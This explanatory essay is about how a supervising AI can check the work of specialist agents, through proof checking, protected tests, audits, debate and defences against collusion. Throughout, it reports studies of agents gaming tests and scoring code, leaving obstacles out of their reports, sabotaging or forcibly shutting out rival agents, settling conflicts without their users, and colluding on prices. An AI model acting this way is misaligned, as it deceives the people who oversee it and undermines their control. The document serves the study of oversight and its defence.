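| Adherence to instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Unjustified confidence (3.6%) |
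| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The group has only one category |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | The group has only one category |

Users complained more than three times as often about agents that took consequential steps without asking (4.2%) as about agents that asked unnecessarily (1.2%). Deceptive optimisation means passing a check without achieving its purpose. For example, one user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. Only 0.6% of the failures involved unnecessary sub-agents or sub-agents with excessive permissions.

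These shares do not measure how often each failure happens, because people post about what annoys them, the sample leans towards coding, and the classifier missed about a third of the failures in a validation sample. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the categories. The number who had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Respondents tended to rate a failure as more serious if they expected it to be harder to notice. Excessive delegation to sub-agents was among the serious, hard-to-notice failures, so its low share of 0.6% is not a good reason to dismiss it.

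People who had experienced a failure most often suggested changing the instructions as a long-term remedy (36% of suggestions). That is a weak defence against an agent that ignores instructions. For failures that involved the limits of autonomy, users tended to suggest changing permissions instead.

Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31% of the total to 21%, while problems with stopping and resources became more common. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users now give them longer tasks. If so, budgets and stopping conditions are becoming more important parts of an assignment.

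### An assignment for the planner

A careless supervisor might write to the planner, "Find out whether compound 12 works against the bacterium. Keep costs down and report back when you are done." The table shows a full assignment, with invented figures, and what could go wrong with the careless version.

| Part | Full assignment | Likely failure of the careless version |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether compound 12 kills the bacterium at doses up to 20 mg per litre, the highest we consider safe for patients. | The planner counts slower growth as success, or finds a dose that works but would poison a patient. |
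| Purpose | The director will use the result to decide whether to test the compound in animals. | It runs a quick screen with too few repeats to support that decision. |
| Limits | Use only strains from the institute's own collection. Test no other compounds. Do not create sub-agents. | It orders samples from a hospital, or adds six similar compounds that look interesting. |
| Permissions | You can read the catalogue of past experiments, and order a batch once the laboratory head has approved it. Both permissions end with this task. | It inherits the supervisor's permissions, including access to the whole budget. |
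| Form of the answer | Return a table of strain, dose, repeat and percentage of cells alive after 24 hours. Include failed runs. | It returns a paragraph about "strong activity" that the analyst cannot check. |
| Test | The analyst will compare treated samples with untreated ones and with samples that received only the solvent. The compound passes if it kills at least 99.9% of cells in every repeat. | It leaves out the solvent-only samples, so nobody can tell whether the compound or the solvent killed the cells. |
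| Budget | Spend at most $5,000 and two weeks, in no more than three batches. | It keeps ordering repeats without getting closer to an answer. |
| When to stop and ask | Stop and tell both the supervisor and the laboratory head if the compound does not dissolve, the untreated bacteria do not grow, or an incubator leaves its temperature range. | A strain that never grew looks like one that the compound killed, and the planner reports a success. |

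The full version still leaves the planner some choices, and stating the purpose helps it handle problems the supervisor did not foresee. If there is only enough compound to test two strains, for example, the planner can choose the two from which the director would learn the most.

The assignment cannot correct the supervisor's own errors. If 20 mg per litre is not a safe dose, the planner will carry out the wrong experiment as instructed. The laboratory head may catch the mistake when approving the batch, but only if the request shows the dose and the reason for it.

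## Checking findings the supervisor could not have made

Once the planner returns its table of results, the supervisor has to decide whether to believe them, and it usually cannot do so by repeating the work. It uses specialists for what it does not know or cannot do. For example, it needs the structure predictor because it cannot predict the enzyme's shape itself. People who evaluate AI systems face the same difficulty. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists expertise, cost and time as the limits on what they can assess.

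Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A supervisor that cannot factor 8,633 can still confirm a specialist's answer of 89 × 97 by multiplying the two numbers. How much easier it is depends on the kind of finding.

### A ranking by checkability

The table ranks five kinds of finding from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Finding | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
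| Formal proof | A program tests every step | A theorem that does not say what people meant |
| Code with tests | Run the tests | Faults that no test covers, and code written only to pass |
| Prediction that an experiment can refute | Run the experiment | Lucky results, and flaws in the experiment's design |
| Claim about a source | Find the passage and read it | Sources that the specialist left out |
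| Judgement of what is promising | Ask experts, or wait for results | Almost anything, until the results arrive |

A supervisor can often ask for a finding in a form that is easier to check. For example, the statistics analyst could submit its analysis code along with its conclusion, so that the supervisor can run the code on data with a known answer.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating research by its output from evaluating it by the process that produced it. Proof checkers and experiments assess the output. When the specialist judges what is promising, the supervisor may have little to go on except the process, such as which alternatives the specialist considered.

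### Proof checking

In proof checking, a specialist writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program tests whether each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. If a step fails, the specialist gets an error message and tries again. Once the program accepts every step, the supervisor can rely on the proof without understanding it.

Google DeepMind published an example on 2 December 2026, in which Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved one case of a 1984 prediction by Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but unique factorisation can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields. The *class group* of a field measures how badly it fails. Cohen and Lenstra predicted the average size of certain parts of these groups, and in the case Cogentic proved, the average is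 exactly 2.

The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), describes how the team works. A scheduler splits the problem into several directions, and independent provers explore them in parallel. One group of reviewers tries to refute each draft separately, while another compares all the drafts from a round to look for errors they share. Both assume that every step is wrong and every citation false until shown otherwise. If a draft fails, the reviewers keep any intermediate result that is still sound, check it again and add it to a permanent record, which also lists dead ends. The scheduler may not take a mathematical position, so it cannot guess the answer or favour a direction.

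The main paper is 191 pages long. Cogentic translated its main theorem into Lean, which accepted the proof without any added axioms. The only human collaborator, the number theorist Carlo Pagano, worked out the central idea from the finished proof. He then generalised it, and the agents used his version to prove further results. The supervisor contributed no mathematical judgement, and the checker could confirm the proof without the human expert understanding it first.

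Two earlier DeepMind systems show how much a proof checker reduces the work of sorting good answers from bad. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, AlphaProof Nexus used the proof checker Lean and solved 9 of the 353 open problems it attempted from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or about 2.5%. Aletheia, which relied on an AI reviewer, attempted 700 problems from the same list in December 2025. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that only 6.5% of its assessable answers were useful. The percentages have different bases, but both systems failed most of the time. Lean rejected AlphaProof Nexus's failed proofs automatically, whereas people had to pick out Aletheia's few useful answers.

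The main weakness of proof checking is that the program cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the statement false. Another requires only that for every point *x* there is a point *y* where the function is at least as large as at *x*. This is trivially true because *y* can be *x*, so a specialised AI could prove it and report success. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of an AI system's translations into Lean changed the meaning in some way.

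Translating an ordinary written argument into Lean can also hide its mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student had multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean would not accept this, so the system corrected the error, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A supervisor that used this method to check a specialist could approve an argument the specialist never made.

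Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. This is much less work than reading 191 pages of proof, but it still takes expertise. *AIProver* (2026) cites an expert review of Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem, which found that Claude was good at repairing proofs but wrote poor definitions.

### Tests that a specialist can game

The supervisor can run tests on code it does not understand, but a specialist may find ways to pass the tests without doing the task. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described models that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When the models were asked about this, their answers indicated that they could recognise it was not what the user wanted. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's figures for one task, on which a model cheated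 80% of the time, and 95% of the time when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. Those models are old, but the result is a good reason to protect the tests rather than rely on an instruction.

The best recent example of protected tests is in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), for which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour and send it to a separate evaluator. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each behaviour entirely secret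 from them.

The evaluator used three to five other benchmarks and calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each:

(*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*)

For example, a model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so agents had to improve on every benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would score zero, whereas the ordinary mean would give it 40%.

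Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for each of the ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the model on the secret benchmark. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison was unequal because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

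To make sure that safety training did not damage the models' other abilities, the evaluator rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But the test of following instructions had only 200 questions, too few to detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on it fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but every method passed. A supervisor should therefore know how large a fault must be for a test to detect it before relying on a pass.

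### Independent replication

A prediction can pass an experimental test by chance. In a replication, the supervisor first records the method and what would count as success. A second specialist or laboratory then repeats the work on fresh samples without seeing the first result, and the supervisor compares the two results.

If the planner screens 200 useless compounds with a test that wrongly passes 5% of them, about 10 will pass. If a fresh test of those 10 makes independent errors at the same rate, only 0.5 will pass again on average. But the repeat result has to count whether the compound passes or fails. If the planner tests one useless compound ten times and reports only the best result, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

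In a similar case, Chen and colleagues' monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for suspected cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Even when every attempt is honest, picking the best of about 150 inflates the winning score, because the top score usually owes something to chance. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the chosen methods a further test that had not been used to select them. Another AI system held conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and the methods reduced it in almost every case. The gains also held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

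To prevent agents from explaining a result after the fact, Chen and colleagues had them describe each method in a short paper before seeing its score, and the software blocked later changes to the paper. The drug programme could do the same with the planner's experimental designs.

Replication's main weakness is that it catches only errors that vary between attempts. If the supplier's batch of compound 12 contains a toxic impurity, every laboratory that uses the batch will see the bacteria die. Two specialists that run on the same model may also miss the same errors. It is therefore better to change the method as well, for example by making a new batch and counting living cells in a different way.

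### Random audit

If repeating everything is impractical, the supervisor can audit a random sample. Once the specialists have finished, software selects some of their subtasks at random, and an auditor examines each one in full, including the raw data and the record of what the specialist did. The specialists must not know in advance which subtasks the software will select. If the sample contains too many bad results, the auditor checks the rest.

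The AI security company Gray Swan published a tracker in December 2026 that gives some idea of how many bad results a supervisor should expect. It measures how often agents cheat, for example by passing a check without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the rates over 25 scenarios were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

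If a project has *N* subtasks and an agent cheats on each with probability *p*, the expected number of bad results is *Np*, and the chance of having none is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For 200 subtasks:

| Cheating rate | Expected bad results | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 4.1% | 8.2 | 0.02% |

Suppose that 8 of the 200 results are bad and the auditor draws 20 at random. The chance of missing all 8 is

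(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (173/193) ≈ 0.42

so the chance of finding at least one is about 58%. Raising that to 95% would take 62 audits, or almost a third of the project. A clean audit of 20 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if 26 of the 200 results were bad, there would still be about a 5% chance of drawing none of them.

Gray Swan's scenarios are tests, so these rates may be too high or too low for a real project. Gray Swan argues that low rates still matter because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. Rates can also vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that it scored 11% on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench. At 11%, 22 of the 200 results would be bad. In some cases, the choice of model matters more than the choice of test. Fakti's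 *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% on Gray Swan's tracker.

The arithmetic also assumes that subtasks are independent. If the same badly designed check appears in 30 subtasks, an agent that games it once may game it every time. Cheating would then come in clusters, making runs with no cheating and runs with a lot of it both more likely. Honest mistakes would add to all these figures.

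An audit's main weakness is that the auditor may not recognise a bad result. If it recognises only half of those it examines, the chance of finding any of the 8 falls from 58% to about 34%. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes this problem at Arcadia Impact, where each automated research run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, described in dense jargon. Researchers who read these records often formed wrong impressions. A specialist's own summary may also mislead. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. The auditor should therefore read the raw data before the summary.

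### Claims about sources

To check a claim about a source, the supervisor opens the source, finds the passage and decides whether it supports the claim. Checking that the source exists is no longer enough. The Decoder reports that Aletheia invented far fewer references once it had web search, but that Aletheia then sometimes cited real papers for claims that were not in them.

When the supervisor cannot see the source, it can give several specialists overlapping parts of the question and look for contradictions. An experiment by Anthropic tested how well models do this without prompting. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it could not observe, such as which of several routes to take. It relied on partly overlapping reports from four scouts, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, the accuracy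 of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

The weaker models would have done better if they had followed a simple rule of ignoring everything a scout said once two others had contradicted it. This works only if the supervisor has arranged for reports to overlap. In the drug programme, it could ask two readers to search different databases for harm to patients, with some journals in both. If one reader reported no harm in a journal where the other had found a case of kidney damage, the supervisor would know to check the first reader's other answers.

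### Critique and debate

In critique, a reviewer looks for faults in a piece of work, the author revises it, and the process repeats until the reviewer has no more objections. This helps a supervisor with limited knowledge because confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. The supervisor might not notice that the planner left out the solvent-only samples, for example, but can quickly confirm it from the table once a reviewer points it out.

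The main weakness is that revision can hide a fault without fixing it. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), about another DeepMind system, calls this "reviewer-pleasing bias". An agent that cannot repair its argument may keep changing it until the reviewer can no longer see what is wrong. A new reviewer who receives the first draft, the final draft and all the earlier objections is more likely to notice an objection that disappeared without an answer.

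In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Each attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge may only have to settle one small disagreement. For example, if one side says that a compound failed because it never dissolved, the judge can ask for the solubility measurement. However, the judge may not know enough to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, and the debaters may never mention the decisive fact.

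Anthropic tested whether agents share decisive facts in ordinary group discussion, which is less structured than a debate. Groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted between two options. The facts that everyone knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

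The agents could evaluate the evidence when they had it, but they did not share it or did not trust the one agent that shared it. A supervisor can reduce this problem by collecting each specialist's findings before discussion starts. It should also ask each one what it knows that the others may not. Anthropic points out that telling the agents to trust one another more would make them easier to deceive. The supervisor therefore needs to weigh a lone dissenter's evidence and not just its willingness to disagree.

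Discussion does not reliably improve human judgement either. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers rated research proposals before and after discussing them in pairs. Their ratings agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. Agreement improved only for ratings given with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a supervisor should ask reviewers how confident they are after a discussion and give less weight to those who are unsure.

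### Training on a weaker overseer's judgements

The methods described so far check one finding at a time. Another approach trains a stronger model on examples that a weaker overseer, either a person or a smaller model, has labelled as well as it can. Researchers then test whether the stronger model has learned the task or merely copied the overseer's mistakes.

A common measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

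(*student* − *overseer*) / (*ceiling* − *overseer*)

Here the ceiling is the stronger model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the overseer is right 60% of the time, the student is right 81% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 21 of the 30 percentage points between the overseer and the ceiling, or 70%.

In April 2026, Anthropic had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to do this training. According to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026), they worked for five days at a total cost of $18,000 and scored 97%, compared with 23% for human researchers. They also tried to game the evaluation in four ways.

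Chen and colleagues tried a related arrangement, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. That version had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but the two models scored almost the same on a general index of capability (156 and 158), so the result is only weak evidence of how a much weaker overseer would perform. It also doesn't show what would happen in a long chain of such overseers.

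The main weakness of this approach is that calculating the recovered share requires correct answers, which researchers have in an experiment but a supervisor that needs this method usually lacks. The supervisor can test the trained specialist only on questions that somebody can already answer, and the result may not carry over to harder ones.

### Judging what is promising

The lowest-ranked items are judgements such as which compound to develop or which line of research to fund. Baig and colleagues tested how well AI models make one such judgement, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The final test has 92 pairs, each chosen because a researcher confidently rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

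Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, or on about 55 pairs, compared with the 46 expected from guessing. No other model clearly beat chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Thinking for longer raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but did not consistently help the other models.

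The test has limits. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models could not search the web. The test also treats other people's opinions, rather than research results, as the right answers. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a test that avoids this by asking models to predict how quickly papers will gather citations, though a paper can gather citations because its subject is fashionable.

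Opus 4.8 was one of the models that did not clearly beat chance at choosing between proposals, but it also powered Chen and colleagues' automated researchers. It did not need good judgement there, because it could try about 150 methods and the evaluator scored each one within hours. Giving the agents an experienced researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results, which suggests that a poor first choice does little harm when feedback is fast and cheap.

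When feedback is slow, the supervisor's judgement matters much more. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. The findings may contain errors that nobody can detect, and many may rest on the same mistaken assumption. Someone who treats those findings as independent evidence will be too confident in the conclusion.

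The drug programme cannot try 150 compounds in animals to see which one works. If the supervisor recommends compound 12 over compound 31, the director should ask it to compare them again in the opposite order, and should disregard the recommendation if the answer changes. A consistent answer is still only an opinion, so the director can get better evidence by asking the supervisor which cheap experiment would be most likely to prove the recommendation wrong, and running that experiment before the animal tests.

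## Shared errors, conflict and collusion among specialists

The checks described so far apply to one finding or one specialist at a time, but a group of specialists can fail even when every member passes these checks. The specialists may all make the same mistake, carry out assignments that cannot all succeed, or cooperate against the people who rely on them to check one another.

### Three checkers with the same blind spot

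Suppose three systems check the planner's reports for errors, and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the chance that an error gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses are cases that all three miss. Those cases alone make up 5% of the errors. Each checker also misses another 5%, spread over the remaining 95% of errors, so it misses 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5.3% of those. If these other misses are independent, the chance that an error gets past all three is

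0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, which is 50 times as high. Testing each checker separately would not reveal the problem, because each still catches 90% of errors. Adding checkers with the same blind spot would hardly help, since the figure can never fall below 5%.

Researchers often measure this overlap as the average correlation *ρ* between the checkers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. They then convert it into an effective number of independent checkers:

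*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In the example, *ρ* is about 0.47, so the three checkers are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.47) ≈ 1.5 independent ones. The institute can never raise this above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.1, by adding more checkers.

### How much language models' errors overlap

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), language models chose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They were still much more accurate than the small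 models, but once one of them has answered, agreement from the other two adds little evidence that the answer is correct.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct 91% of the time, whereas equally accurate but independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Some of the questions are ambiguous even to people, but difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall.

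Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models. Question difficulty explained little of it, so the cause is still unclear.

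This overlap distorts a supervisor's view of its specialists. Goel and colleagues had models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Models gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. According to Kim, Garg and colleagues, this can happen because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. A supervisor that marks by its own knowledge will therefore underrate a specialist that knows more than it does.

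The overlap may be even greater in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A director who asks three models whether compound 12 will succeed in animals may therefore learn little more than from asking one.

### When every agent makes the same choice

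Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices when no answer is right or wrong. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a shared programming project, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Several agents in a writing workshop independently called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In another group told to build something impressive, more than half the agents built one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems.

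A choice that is harmless for one agent can disable a system when every agent makes it. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A test of any one agent might have shown that it was persistent, but not that many such agents would overwhelm the system.

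Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that this depends on their instructions and willingness to cooperate. A limit on how often each agent can make requests, enforced by the queue, would not depend on either. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and come from different developers. A hierarchy that starts many copies of one model with the same prompt has little of that variety. If the drug programme's supervisor creates several literature readers, it should therefore start each one on a different database, or they may all run the same search.

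### Three agents with incompatible assignments

In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Each assignment was reasonable, but only one could succeed. The copies worked on one shared system for up to four hours, and at first none knew about the others.

With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and recorded how each ended: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one agent gave up, the agents reached a truce, or the conflict never settled. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce.

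The 98% figure overstates Mythos 5's restraint, because in some of its runs, and in some with Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

Agents can also reach a truce without consulting the people they work for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see whose version performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The contests were better than sabotage, but the people who gave the assignments should have made the decision. In many of the other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which is what a principal should want.

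In a hierarchy, the supervisor is usually responsible for such conflicts because it wrote the assignments. It can prevent many of them by listing what each specialist will change and letting only one specialist control each shared resource. Suppose one planner in the drug programme needs an incubator at 37°C and another needs it at 30°C. If both can set the temperature, they may keep resetting it and ruin both experiments. If a single booking system controls the incubator, it refuses the second planner's request, and that planner has to wait. The supervisor should also instruct each specialist to stop and report if something keeps undoing its work, since the cause may be another specialist with a legitimate task.

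### Why a supervisor might cover for a worker

Collusion is the opposite problem, and economists studied it in human organisations first. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; final version 1986) describes a model with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived, while the supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty.

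If the supervisor and the worker cannot make secret deals, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie. The owner can then pay the worker less when the report is bad. If secret deals are possible and a bad report would cost the worker $100, the worker would gain by paying the supervisor up to $100 to hide the faults, and the supervisor would gain by accepting. In Tirole's example, the owner then learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire a supervisor.

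Colluders need not exchange money, and Tirole expected that they usually would not. If an AI supervisor and a specialist both score well when projects finish on time, each could benefit from approving the other's weak work.

Tirole's result has exceptions. If the owner can observe something linked to the parts' true quality, such as customers' complaints, the owner can tie the supervisor's pay to it. Tirole also argued that long relationships make collusion easier, which helps explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. The institute can easily avoid such relationships by starting a fresh reviewer for every task, with no memory of the specialist it is reviewing.

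### Is collusion between AI systems fragile?

Drexler wanted to use very capable AI systems to answer questions about AI safety, even if no single system could be trusted. The usual objection was that the systems would collude to deceive people. Drexler replied in 2019 that collusion depends on conditions designers can change. Collusion is easier when the systems are few and alike, meet repeatedly, and can see one another's actions. It is also easier when a partial conspiracy is enough and when all the systems know that these conditions hold. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later version of the argument, adds free communication as another condition.

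Drexler argues that good design reverses most of these conditions. In such a design, several different systems propose answers and different critics look for faults, and any one critic could expose a deception. Each system starts without memory of earlier questions and receives only the information its task requires. He adds that a system that can infer that others like it exist would also infer that different ones exist, and that joining them in deceiving people would be risky.

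Suppose each of ten critics has a 30% chance of exposing a deception. If they act independently, the deception goes undetected with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten are copies that behave identically, that probability rises to 70%. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the critics being independent, which the measurements above give reason to doubt.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that if 20 systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to find an arrangement that stops them. The systems could cooperate without similar goals, as long as each had something to gain. They could also predict one another's reasoning, which people could not, so people would be left out of any deal. Yudkowsky adds that systems set to watch one another have to think about deception, whereas a system that thinks only about engineering does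 not. He accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but mainly doubts that they would be useful enough to protect people from stronger ones.

Drexler answers that he claimed only that some sets of systems will not collude, so an example of a set that would collude does not refute him. This is logically correct but of limited use to a designer, who needs to know how likely a particular set is to collude. Other critics raise more practical problems. Copies of one model may have no reason to expose each other, language models share much of their training text, and it is hard to restrict communication between systems on the internet. Drexler accepts that people may need to treat copies as a single source of information. He adds that people can restrict what copies learn from one another and can rerun a copy from a saved state to see whether it behaves differently.

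Anthropic's pricing experiment partly tests the argument. Between three and eight agents sold goods that had cost each of them the same, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. A seller can normally win customers in such a market by undercutting the others. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

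| Condition that helps collusion | In the pricing game | How a designer could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes, three to eight | Use more proposers and critics |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | No, since one seller could undercut the rest | Let a single objection reopen a result |
| Similar actors | Largely, with the same costs and the same goal | Use different models in opposed roles |
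| Free communication | Only in some runs | Allow only the messages a task needs |
| Repeated, visible decisions | Yes | Take sealed bids once |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Yes, one agent noted that all had the same costs | Tell each system only what its task requires |

The result is consistent with Drexler's argument, because the game met most of his conditions for easy collusion. It also shows that changing one or two of those conditions is not enough to prevent collusion. Any seller could have broken the arrangement by undercutting the others, and closing the private channel did not end the collusion because prices carried the information. The experiment did not test the design Drexler recommends, in which diverse systems make single decisions that the others cannot see.

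Similar agents do not always cooperate, either. In another of Anthropic's games, agents could repeatedly cooperate with or betray one another. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's rewards. In a real incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agents that were meant to work separately coordinated.

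### Countermeasures and their costs

Using different models reduces shared errors and makes it harder for the systems to rely on identical reasoning. Running one model several times does almost nothing. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports a median correlation of 1.00 between repeated runs of the same model, compared with about 0.6 between open models from different families. (These correlations are between the models' underlying scores, so they are not directly comparable with those between errors.)

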